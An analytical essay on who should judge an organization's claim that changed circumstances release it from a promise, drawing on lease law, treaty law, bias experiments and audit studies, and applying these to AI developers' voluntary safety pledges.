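# Who Decides When Changed Circumstances Release an Organization from Its Promises

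## Changed circumstances and the question of who decides

A changed-circumstances claim is a promisor's claim that later events have ended or reduced what it owes under a promise. States make such claims about treaties, companies about contracts and undertakings to regulators, and charities about the purposes for which donors gave them money. AI developers now make them about their public pledges on safety and self-governance. In each field, some rule or habit determines who judges the claim and whether the promisor must keep performing while it waits for an answer.

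A dispute over a London office lease illustrates the problem. The European Medicines Agency, a European Union body, held a 25-year lease at Canary Wharf from October 2014, with no right to end it early. In August 2017, a year after Britain voted to leave the Union, the agency wrote to its landlords that if Brexit occurred "we will be treating that event as a frustration of the Lease". Frustration is the doctrine by which English law ends a contract when later events would make performance radically different from what the parties undertook. The landlords disagreed, and because the letter left them and their lenders unsure of two decades of rent, they asked the High Court of Justice to declare that the lease would still bind the agency. Mr Justice Marcus Smith delivered the judgment, *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), five weeks before Britain was due to leave.

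Smith accepted much of the agency's account. He called Brexit "a seismic event" and found that it was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011, when the two sides first agreed terms. But he held the agency to the lease because its terms already covered the agency's departure, whatever the reason. The agency could assign the lease or sublet the premises, and if it could do neither, it had to keep them and pay. The judge gave the agency permission to appeal on condition that it kept complying with the lease in the meantime, according to Wilberforce's *Canary Wharf v European Medicines Agency* (2019), a note from the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel to both sides. By July the agency had withdrawn the appeal, Out-Law (2019) reported. It had taken one of the options the judge identified, subletting all its space to the office company WeWork until the lease ends in June 2039, according to the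 European Medicines Agency's *EMA confirms WeWork as new sub-tenant for 30 Churchill Place*.

A dispute like this raises three questions: whether conditions changed in the way the promisor says, whether the change is enough to release it, and who decides the first two. The landlords treated the first two separately, as did the judge. The landlords contested many of the agency's claims about what would change, but mainly argued that Brexit could not end the lease even if all of them were true. The judge agreed that Brexit would weaken the agency's legal immunities in Britain, but thought this too small a matter to release it. He rejected the agency's claim that it would lose the legal capacity to deal with premises outside the European Union.

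The agency had announced its own view, but under English law the announcement did not release it from its promise. One plausible reason for this rule is that a promisor with a lot at stake has an incentive to find the change large, even if it is sincere and may be right. The agency's rent and service charges came to about €17.7 million in 2017. A promisor may also count its own side's choices among the changed circumstances. The agency argued that paying for two headquarters would damage its work. The High Court of Justice called this a clear case of self-induced frustration, since the extra cost came from new obligations in Amsterdam that nobody seemed to have worked out how to fund.

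Thomas Hobbes made the point about judges in general terms in 1651, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces. He considers two parties who each promise to perform later, with no power above them. Any reasonable suspicion voids such a covenant, because the parties are "judges of the justnesse of their own fears". If a common power over them can compel performance, the covenant holds. Hobbes adds that the cause of fear must arise after the promise, as "some new fact", since whatever did not stop a man from promising should not excuse him from performing. Hobbes's worry, that the other side would not perform, is narrower than the agency's. But on his account, too, the effect of a new fact on a promise depends on whether anyone other than the parties can judge it.

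### Four ways to allocate the decision

Suppose a ferry company promises an island village a daily winter crossing for ten years. In the fourth year, the county opens a bridge, and the company says nobody needs the ferry any more. The villagers reply that high winds close the bridge for much of January.

Under **self-certified release**, the promise ends when the company itself declares that the conditions for ending it exist. The original promise might have lasted "for as long as the company considers the service necessary", which lawyers call a self-judging clause. The company posts a notice on the quay and stops sailing, and the villagers' complaints don't change what it owes.

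Under **after-the-fact review**, the company may still act on its own view and tie up the boat, but it answers for the decision if a judge later disagrees. If a shopkeeper who lost a month's deliveries sues in the spring and the judge finds that the bridge was no substitute, the company pays, though the ruling can't restore the service the villagers lost over the winter. How much this restrains the company depends partly on whether the shopkeeper has standing, the legal right to bring that particular complaint. It also depends on the standard of review, since a judge who asks only whether the company acted in good faith will accept claims of changed circumstances that a judge who decides the matter afresh would reject.

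**Prior approval** shifts the burden of waiting to the company, which must keep its promise and run the boat until someone else, perhaps the county transport office, agrees to the release. If the office is slow or wrongly refuses, the company pays for a season of empty crossings.

**Neutral adjudication** means a decision by a body that gains nothing from the outcome and whose ruling the company must follow, such as an arbitrator from the mainland whom both sides accept. The arbitrator might rule before the boat stops or months later, so neutral adjudication can be combined with either prior approval or after-the-fact review. Prior approval need not be neutral. If the company needs the village council's consent, the decision falls to people who want the boat whatever the bridge can do. The county transport office is not clearly more neutral, because it just built the bridge.

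Real arrangements mix these approaches. The medicines agency tried something close to self-certification. The landlords responded by seeking neutral adjudication, and they sued early enough that the ruling came before the event it concerned. The condition on the appeal then worked rather like prior approval, because the agency had to keep meeting its obligations while it argued that it didn't have to.

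### What makes a decider neutral

A body counts as a neutral decider if it has no stake in the outcome, has access to the facts, can bind the promisor, and gives reasons. These four tests partly overlap with a standard account of accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens three conditions for holding an agent to account: others can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. When rating institutions, Rost also asks whether the body is independent and has shown that it enforces.

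Some decision-makers have more of a stake in the answer than others. A judge draws the same salary whichever side wins, while an auditor who hopes for next year's contract could lose it by giving an unwelcome answer. The person relying on the promise also has a stake, as Canary Wharf's landlords did in collecting their rent, though this is easy to overlook when the promisor's self-interest is so visible.

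The decider's access to the facts matters most when the promisor holds them. The agency had to put its budget in evidence, and once the judge, Smith, could examine it, he did not accept that the agency would necessarily have to pay two rents from its existing funds. A decider who cannot bind the parties is only an adviser. Reasons, which in Smith's judgment ran to 259 numbered paragraphs, let both sides check that the decider considered separately whether conditions had changed and whether the change was enough. They also show later promisors what kind of change would release them.

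Many reviewers pass some of the tests and fail others. The AI developer Anthropic has a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) said outside experts would review its published risk reports in certain circumstances. It promised reviewers free of major conflicts of interest, with unredacted or minimally redacted access, who would subject the company's reasoning to public review. This arrangement largely meets the tests of facts and reasons, but it meets the test of stake less fully because Anthropic appoints the reviewers and the announcement mentions no power to bind the company.

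### Release, amendment, waiver and breach

An onlooker who sees a ferry stay at the quay cannot tell what has happened to the promise. There are four possibilities, which differ in who agreed to what.

If the bridge really does end all or part of the company's obligation, the company has a *release*, even if the villagers object. An *amendment* needs both sides to agree. The company and the village might agree that the boat will sail only on days when the bridge closes, and that then becomes the promise. Lawyers often call this a modification. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, an American legal text, distinguishes it from *waiver*, where one party intentionally gives up a right that it knows it has. The village waives its right if it lets the company skip a week for repairs. In guidance for commercial lawyers, LexisNexis considers waiver suitable when the parties want a one-time exception and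 no permanent change, and notes that a party who grants a revocable waiver cannot take it back once the other has reasonably relied on it. The company commits a *breach* if it stops while it still owes the crossing and nobody with the right to excuse it has done so.

The person to whom a promise is owed can always release the promisor. Philosophers who agree on little else about promising include this power in their accounts. T. M. Scanlon's principle requires the promisor to perform unless it has a special justification or the promisee consents to its not performing. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee has a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in the matter. Because the right is theirs, the villagers don't have to be neutral and may give or refuse consent out of self-interest. A promisor therefore needs to claim changed circumstances only when the promisee refuses,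 or when nobody can find a promisee to ask.

It also follows that when an organization cites changed circumstances for not keeping a promise, its act could often count as either release or breach until somebody with authority decides which it is. An organization that decides for itself whether it has been released is also judging whether it broke its promise.

### Promises without a counterparty

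The question of who decides is especially acute for AI labs' promises, because most of them are public statements, charters or voluntary policies that name no counterparty and no forum for disputes. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Under that release condition, a company might decide that a new statute covers the same issues and that its commitment has lapsed, and a critic who reads the statute differently would have no obvious place to challenge that decision.

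The labs' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, leave similar gaps. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Some companies had also loosened their wording between versions without explaining why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell an honest adaptation from a weaker commitment.

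One could object that such documents are not promises. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that "promises are always to some person or persons", who must be free to refuse them, and nobody in particular accepted a lab's safety policy. Judith Jarvis Thomson instead treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor's performance. A company that publishes a safety pledge so that governments, employees and rivals will act on it seems to issue such an invitation. On either view, the pledge has no identifiable promisee who could waive it or accept or refuse an amendment.

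The law mostly does not settle who decides. Under the standard American definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, a contract is a promise that the law recognises as a duty to perform or provides a remedy for breaking. A unilateral policy on a company's website will often meet neither condition. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. It provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

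OpenAI and Anthropic provide two test cases. OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its founding nonprofit's oversight of the business. After more than a year of review, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection to a later plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

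A statement of no objection means that the attorney general's office will not oppose a transaction, but it is not a ruling that the transaction is lawful. Still, OpenAI's critics had an official they could appeal to, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the organization's charitable assets. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to the same official, the company's lawyers accused the petitioners of serious misconceptions and affirmed its ongoing commitment to its founding principles.

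Anthropic describes its change as a revision of a voluntary framework that it always meant to keep flexible, and it lists three further versions by the end of May 2026. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

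## Arguments for and against letting the promisor judge

The standard argument against letting promisors certify their own release rests on an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be judge in their own cause". Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds it in Roman emperor Justinian's law code and in Bonham's Case, an English decision of 1610. A college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without a licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that its officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. James Madison later extended the maxim to legislatures, warning that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity".

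For a changed-circumstances claim, the argument runs as follows:

1. A promisor gains from release.
2. The prospect of gain distorts its judgment about whether conditions have changed enough.
3. Outsiders cannot tell its true claims from its false ones.
4. So if the promisor's own declaration ends the promise, other people have less reason to rely on it.

Hobbes had a second argument, which works even if the prospect of gain doesn't distort the promisor's judgment. He thought that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", but added that even if a man were fit, equity would forbid him to judge, because the other side could claim the same right. If the ferry company may declare that nobody needs the boat, the villagers may declare that they do, and the dispute remains unsettled.

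The promisor usually gains from release, since one that was content to go on performing would have no reason to claim it. But making the claim may also harm its reputation. When delegates at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 debated whether members of Congress should set their own pay, Roger Sherman worried that they would set it too low. Vermeule reads this as a worry that people who decide their own case in public may try too hard to look disinterested. The promisor's gain should therefore be measured after subtracting any loss of reputation, and it could be small for a promisor that the public watches closely.

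### How self-interest affects judgment

The best-known experiments on self-serving judgment use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Two people receive the same 27 pages of testimony and background. One plays the plaintiff, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the defendant. Each predicts what a judge who read the same pages awarded. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in early versions the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice the defendants'. The paper's own experiment offered participants money or course credit for an accurate guess, so they had no reason to exaggerate, but plaintiffs who had no special instructions still predicted about $22,000 more than defendants. The participants seem to have believed their predictions, so a promisor's sincerity is weak evidence that its claim is right.

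*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information, and reports the bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports that extra background material made people's judgments of fairness more self-serving, and that people remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

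The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an influential 1995 version in which some participants learned their role before reading the file and others afterwards. Those who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless count the replication as successful. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role.

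Training and experience do not reliably remove the bias. Spamann (2024) cites a study in which law students at the end of a moot court competition still overrated the side they had argued, after a median of more than 30 hours' work. Practising lawyers' predictions also favour their own clients, though Spamann notes that lawyers have some choice over whom they represent, so some may have picked the side they already thought stronger. Clients with money at stake make similar mistakes. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law-journal article on settlement decisions, reports that in a set of civil cases, 61% of the plaintiffs who refused an offer and went to trial won less than the offer. Overconfidence is one possible reason, but the article also mentions lawyers' fees and poor advice.

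One remedy for this bias worked well in the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues asked half of their 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's ruling was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. An organization could use the same method at little expense by having its staff write the case against release before the board votes. But the students had a reason to assess their case accurately, because overrating it cost them money when the judge ruled, while a promisor that certifies its own release never faces such a ruling.

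### When the promisor hires the judge

A promisor may instead pay an outsider to judge. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such an arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants there were claiming to meet pollution limits rather than asking for release from them, but their auditors had the same incentives as an outsider paid by a promisor. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while measuring a textile plant's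 pollution properly cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers took 473 plants and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under different rules for two years. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings.
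- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, while 59% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their honesty or skill. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, although the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

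Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. AI labs usually do choose their own outside reviewers. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change mattered on its own. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

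The engineers' visits also qualify the claim that outsiders cannot tell true claims from false ones, because in Gujarat they could once somebody paid for the measurements. Before that, the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it gave them only a cursory look, and a plant gained little from an honest report. This supports the argument's conclusion, because readers who cannot tell good reports from bad ones discount them all. But a reviewer would do no better than the public if even an expert with full access could not establish whether conditions had changed. The case for review is strongest where the public cannot see the facts but a reviewer with access can check them.

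### What an imperfect reviewer changes

Suppose 100 organizations have each made a promise, and conditions truly change for 20 of them. All 20 claim release, and half of the other 80 also claim it, from bias or dishonesty. Only 20 of the 60 claims are true, so a claim without other evidence has a one in three chance of being true. If each organization judges its own claim, all 60 stop keeping their promises.

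A reviewer who rejects 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones would turn down 32 of the 40 false claims and 2 of the 20 true ones. That would leave 26 releases, of which 18 are justified, so an outsider who hears that an organization has won its release could be about 69% confident that conditions really changed. However, 2 of the original 100 organizations would have to keep promises that should no longer bind them.

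| Per 100 promises | Self-certified release | Reviewer, same claims | Reviewer who deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False claims | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Releases | 60 | 26 | 20 |
| Share of releases that are justified | 33% | 69% | 90% |
| Wrongful releases | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Promisors wrongly held to their word | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewer prevents 32 wrongful releases and wrongly holds 2 organizations to their promises. Leaving aside fees and delay, review does more good than harm unless wrongly holding a promisor is more than 16 times as harmful as wrongly releasing one. The ratio depends heavily on how often conditions change. If they truly changed in 60 cases out of 100, and half of the other 40 organizations made false claims, the same reviewer would prevent 16 wrongful releases and wrongly hold 6 organizations to their promises, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. A promisor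 in a fast-moving field therefore has some grounds to argue that review will often hold it to an outdated promise.

The last column shows what happens if review also reduces the number of false claims, here from 40 to 10. Review deters false claims only if making a claim is a burden. Suppose release is worth 100 to an organization and a false claim has a 20% chance of success. If making a claim is no burden, the false claim is worth trying. If preparing the evidence and facing public questions is a burden equivalent to losing 30, a false claim loses 10 on average, while a true claim, with its 90% chance of success, still gains 60. A burden above 90 would deter true claims too, and more organizations would keep performing when they no longer should.

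Deterrence also makes a reviewer's record harder to interpret. In the middle column the reviewer rejects 34 of 60 claims, and in the last column only 10 of 30. If deterrence eliminated every false claim, review would be working at its best, but the only rejections left would be the two mistaken ones. A critic who looked only at the rulings would conclude that the reviewer never caught anyone and sometimes obstructed honest organizations.

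### The case for self-judgment

Vermeule calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. He points out that many officials in American public law judge their own cause. Legislators draw the boundaries of their own districts, judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias, and agencies decide cases they chose to bring. In his view, impartiality is one good among several, and anyone who invokes the maxim must still show that an impartial judge is available and would do more good than harm.

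Sometimes no impartial judge is available. When federal judges sue over cuts to judicial pay, every judge who could hear the case has a stake in it, and the courts let one of them hear it anyway. An independent body may also soon lose its independence. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the commission responsible for drawing electoral districts impartially. This objection to outside judges is weak when an ordinary court can rule on a lease, but stronger in a small technical field, where most people who understand the question may work for the promisor, compete with it or hope for its business.

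Expertise raises a similar difficulty, because the people with the most at stake have the strongest reason to learn the facts. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, an arrangement much like the one Coke had condemned. The Court thought that banning it would end too many procedures that worked well. A promisor likewise knows more than any reviewer about its costs, its technology and what performance involves. The laboratory evidence weakens this defence, since people with more information also found more support for their own side. A common compromise is for the promisor to supply the evidence and someone else to decide, but some knowledge comes from experience and is hard to put into a file, so the reviewer will still miss some of what the promisor knows.

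Review also takes time. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon rebels without waiting for Congress by arguing that "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal". If each promise in the example has six years left to run and prior approval takes six months, the 18 organizations that deserve release and get it will perform for a combined nine extra years, and the two that the reviewer wrongly refuses will perform for a combined twelve. Delay then causes almost as much unwarranted performance as error does, and even a reviewer who made no errors would cause delay. If review happens after the fact, the promisee bears the wait instead.

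Reviewers also have biases. Chen's *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* discusses how factors outside the law influence judges' decisions and how judges differ from one another. Some of these errors probably cancel out over many cases, whereas self-interest always pushes a promisor towards release. But other errors consistently favor one side. James Landis, who defended the powers of American agencies in the 1930s, complained that judges formed their opinions in an earlier era and imposed the views of "the day before yesterday". That bias is a particular problem in disputes over changed circumstances, because a judge who still pictures the world as it was will tend to underestimate the change.

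Finally, strict review may lead organizations to promise less. An organization that expects a reviewer to hold it to its word, sometimes wrongly, may stay silent or choose vaguer language. Vermeule's closest argument, about what he calls institutional energy, is that rules that give people a reason to do nothing are harmful where activity is valuable. But review could also have the opposite effect, because a promisor gains more when people believe its promise, and an honest organization might welcome review that makes its word credible. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the organization gains from being believed. A borrower gets a lower interest rate, while a company that publishes a voluntary pledge may get only some goodwill, and might give up the pledge rather than accept a judge. The hedged wording that Stelling and colleagues found in AI labs' safety frameworks shows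 how easily a promisor can commit to less, but not that fear of review was the reason, since hardly anyone was in a position to review the commitments.

Where Vermeule finds self-judgment allowable, he looks for what he calls substitute protections against its risks. Each house of Congress may expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a bare majority to purge its opponents. A president may pardon friends but cannot use a pardon to protect anyone from impeachment. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, where referees cost too much, players call the balls on their own side of the net, and the prospect of retaliation keeps many of the calls fair. Players make more self-serving calls near the end of a match, when they have less retaliation to fear.

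An organization that judges its own promises could adopt similar protections, such as requiring a supermajority vote of its board or a waiting period before the release takes effect, though neither would make the board neutral. Many of the officials Vermeule discusses also answer to voters, rival branches of government or higher courts, while a private promisor may answer to none of these. The tennis example suggests that an organization's reason to judge small promises fairly, which is that it expects to make many more, may fail when one very large promise is at stake.

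### Charging for release

The economics of escape clauses in trade agreements suggests a way to limit false claims of changed circumstances without having a judge check them. A government that agrees to keep its tariffs low does not know which of its industries imports will later hurt, or how hard those industries will press for protection. If it can never raise a tariff again, it may refuse to make deep cuts. If it can raise tariffs whenever it says conditions have changed, its trading partners gain little from the agreement. An escape clause lets the government raise a tariff temporarily if it offers its partners compensation or accepts that they will raise barriers of their own.

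An exit fee separates organizations whose conditions have changed from those whose conditions haven't, because changed conditions make performance a heavier burden. Suppose that keeping a promise costs the promisor 10 if conditions have changed and 2 if they haven't, and that losing the performance costs the promisee 5. With an exit fee of 5, the 20 organizations in the earlier example whose conditions changed will pay and leave, while the other 80 will stay. Nobody examines evidence, no organization is wrongly released or refused, and the fee covers the promisee's loss. All 100 organizations would leave if the fee were below 2. With a fee above 10, none would leave, and some would not have made the promise at all.

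Letting the promisor leave for a fee works only if its wish to leave reflects the change in conditions. Suppose another island offers the ferry company so much for its boat that serving the village now costs it 15 in lost income. The company will pay the fee, even if the village needs the crossing as much as ever. That may be acceptable in a commercial bargain, since the village is compensated and the boat goes where people will pay more for it. But it is a serious flaw in a promise meant to hold when breaking it is most profitable, such as a pledge to stop dangerous work, because a rich enough company could treat the fee as a business expense. A poor promisor, meanwhile, might be unable to pay even when conditions have undoubtedly changed.

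Somebody must also set and collect the fee. If the promisee sets the amount, it is judging its own case, so the parties may still need a neutral body to decide how much harm the exit does. That can be easier than deciding whether conditions have changed enough, particularly when the harm is lost trade with a market value. Assessing the harm is much harder when it is a risk to the public or cannot be undone. Trade rules combine the two methods. A World Trade Organization member that restricts a damaging surge of imports may have to accept equivalent restrictions in return, but its partners can also ask a panel to decide whether the surge and the damage justified the measure.

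Requiring the promisor to pay for leaving can therefore replace a judge when the loss is measurable, an identifiable promisee can receive the payment, and both sides would regard it as a fair substitute for performance. A public pledge with no counterparty usually meets none of these conditions. The promisor may still lose reputation by breaking the pledge, but it has some control over how much. The more people it persuades that circumstances have changed, the less reputation it loses, whether or not the claim is true.

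## Treaties: notice, objection and settlement under the Vienna Convention

A treaty always has another party, whom a state claiming changed circumstances can notify and who may object. Often no court can settle the dispute, because an international court can hear a case between states only if both have consented at some point. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a general code for making and ending treaties that governments adopted in 1969, prescribes a procedure for these claims, but the procedure usually does not lead to a binding decision.

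Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end, leave or suspend a treaty if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the remaining obligations. It may not do so if the treaty establishes a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

In *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice took the "negative and conditional wording" of Article 62 as a sign that the plea of fundamental change of circumstances is for exceptional cases only. A state that invokes Article 62 makes a claim, which doesn't end the treaty by itself. Articles 65 to 68 govern what the state must do next.

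### From notice to termination

The Court of Justice of the European Communities summarised Article 65 in *A. Racke (External relations)* (1998), a case about wine from Yugoslavia. With the three articles that follow it, the procedure runs like this:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing. It names the measure it proposes, such as suspension or termination, and gives its reasons.
2. It waits at least three months after they receive the notice. The wait may be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define.
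3. If nobody objects in that time, the state may carry out the measure.
4. If another party objects, they must look for a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which range from negotiation and mediation to arbitration and courts.
5. If they have found no solution 12 months after the objection, any party to the dispute may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation.
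6. To end or suspend the treaty, the state sends the others a formal instrument, separate from the original notice. If its head of state, head of government or foreign minister did not sign the instrument, they may ask for proof of the signatory's authority.
7. The state may revoke the notice or the instrument at any time before it takes effect.

A government must commit itself to particular reasons in its notice before it knows how its treaty partners will answer them. Because it can still back down later, it can use a notice to open a renegotiation and stay in the treaty if it gets better terms.

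An annex to the Convention sets out how conciliation works. Each side appoints two conciliators, only one of whom may be its own national. These four choose a fifth, who chairs the commission, from a list of jurists that the Secretary-General keeps. If a government refuses to appoint anyone, the Secretary-General fills the seats, so a refusal cannot block the commission. The commission hears the parties, examines their claims and objections, and proposes a settlement by majority vote. The United Nations pays its expenses.

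The procedure can take almost three years. Suppose a state sends its notice on 1 January 2027 and a partner objects on 31 March. Either may request conciliation from 31 March 2028. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the commission will be complete by late July, or by late November if the Secretary-General has to fill every seat. It then has 12 months to report, so its report would be due in the second half of 2029.

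The claimant's position in the meantime is less clear than it should be. Article 65 gives permission to act only to a state that has met no objection. This implies that the treaty still binds while the parties look for a solution, though none of the four articles states this outright. On that reading, the procedure begins as a form of prior approval in which a partner's silence counts as consent.

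### Why the procedure has no binding judge

For an Article 62 claim, the conciliators' report is not binding, even in its findings of fact. The commission can be fairly neutral, in that its members have little stake in the outcome, and it has a good chance of learning the facts, but it can only recommend. The annex also does not require anyone to publish the report, so a state that ignores it may not even suffer much damage to its reputation.

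Article 66 of the Convention does not give a state that disputes a claim of changed circumstances the right to seek a binding judgment from the International Court of Justice. It does give that right when states disagree about whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory rule of international law, which is a rule that no treaty can override, such as the prohibition of genocide. Either state may then go to the Court once 12 months have passed without a solution, unless both prefer arbitration.

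The parties can still obtain a binding decision if they have accepted a court's jurisdiction in some other way, such as through a clause in the treaty or an agreement made after the dispute begins. Article 65 leaves any such commitment in force. If the treaty contains a security exception that the state judges for itself, the state may not need Article 62.

The drafting history helps explain the split. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included a rule on fundamental change in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). The General Assembly then called a conference to turn the draft into a convention (Schwelb, 1969, *Fundamental Change of Circumstances*). Under the draft, parties who disagreed about a claim had to seek a peaceful solution, but neither could take the other to court.

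Turkey thought this left "an obvious lack of balance", according to a record of governments' comments from AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization. It was willing to see the law develop, but wanted every new element matched by one that protected stability. It singled out the draft articles on peremptory rules and on changed circumstances, which both gave states a way out of treaties without letting their partners take the dispute to a judge. In the same record, Ceylon worried that some articles were too uncertain to win general acceptance, and expected the idea of fundamental change in particular to cause difficulties.

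If nobody can say in advance what counts as a fundamental change, a promisor who judges its own claim has wide discretion to favour itself. But a court applying such a vague rule would have wide discretion too, and many governments did not want to hand over decisions about vital interests on those terms. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed compulsory adjudication, as did many newly independent states. The Permanent Court of International Justice had already recognised a similar difficulty in *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and District of Gex* (1932). It regarded tariff concessions as a question of competing economic interests rather than of law, and thought that no government could safely let an outsider settle it.

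The final text separated the two subjects Turkey had raised, sending disputes about peremptory rules to the International Court of Justice and disputes about changed circumstances to conciliators. Conciliation was a compromise between states that wanted a judge for changed-circumstances claims and states that opposed one. A state could not refuse to take part, but it could reject the result.

### When nobody objects, or nobody will go to court

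If no other party objects to the notice within three months, the claimant may go ahead, and no one outside its government checks whether circumstances changed. The other parties may stay silent because they agree with the claim or because they think the treaty is not worth a dispute. In both cases, the claimant comes close to certifying its own release. The right to object is a stronger safeguard in a treaty with many parties, because one objection is enough to stop the claimant from relying on silence.

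A state does not lose its claim by skipping the notice, because Article 65 allows it to send one later, in answer to another party that demands performance or alleges a breach. This protects a government that had a good claim but was careless about procedure. It also weakens the incentive to give notice first, although a late notice may not excuse what the state had already failed to do.

If a partner objects and neither side has accepted a court, the procedure ends with the conciliators' report, even if the dispute continues. The claimant may then send its formal instrument and consider the treaty over, while its partner considers this a breach and retaliates. Each then judges its own case, much as Hobbes expected of parties with no common power above them.

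The procedure may still help, because it gives the partner time to prepare, requires the claimant to put its reasons in writing and lets a five-member conciliation commission examine them. None of these steps depends on a court, so they could be a model for AI labs' pledges. However, they do much less to restrain a government that has already decided to leave a treaty than one that wants its partners to consider it reliable.

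### Four claims that reached judges

States have rarely disputed such claims before a court. In three well-known cases between states and one brought by a private company, the promisor had acted on its own view before the judges ruled. The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) was the quickest because an existing agreement gave the Court authority.

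| Who claimed release | What it had already done | How the case reached a judge | Time until the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Moved its customs posts to the Swiss border in 1923 | Special agreement with Switzerland | 8 years 7 months | Claim failed |
| Iceland | Issued rules for a 50-mile fishing limit in July 1972 | Court clause in a 1961 agreement | Under 7 months, on jurisdiction | Claim failed |
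| Hungary | Abandoned building work, then announced termination in May 1992 | Special agreement with Slovakia | 5 years 4 months from the notice | Claim failed |
| European Community | Suspended trade concessions in November 1991 | Importer's lawsuit in Germany | 6 years 7 months | Suspension stood |

France's case concerned the countryside around Geneva. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 required France and the Kingdom of Sardinia to keep their customs posts behind the border, so that goods from Geneva could enter these "free zones" duty-free. France took over Sardinia's obligations when it annexed Savoy in 1860. In 1923 it moved its posts up to the border without Switzerland's consent. Its main argument in court was that the Treaty of Versailles had ended the zones. It also argued that the zones had existed because Geneva was practically a free-trade area, and that Switzerland had ended this condition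 by introducing federal customs in 1849.

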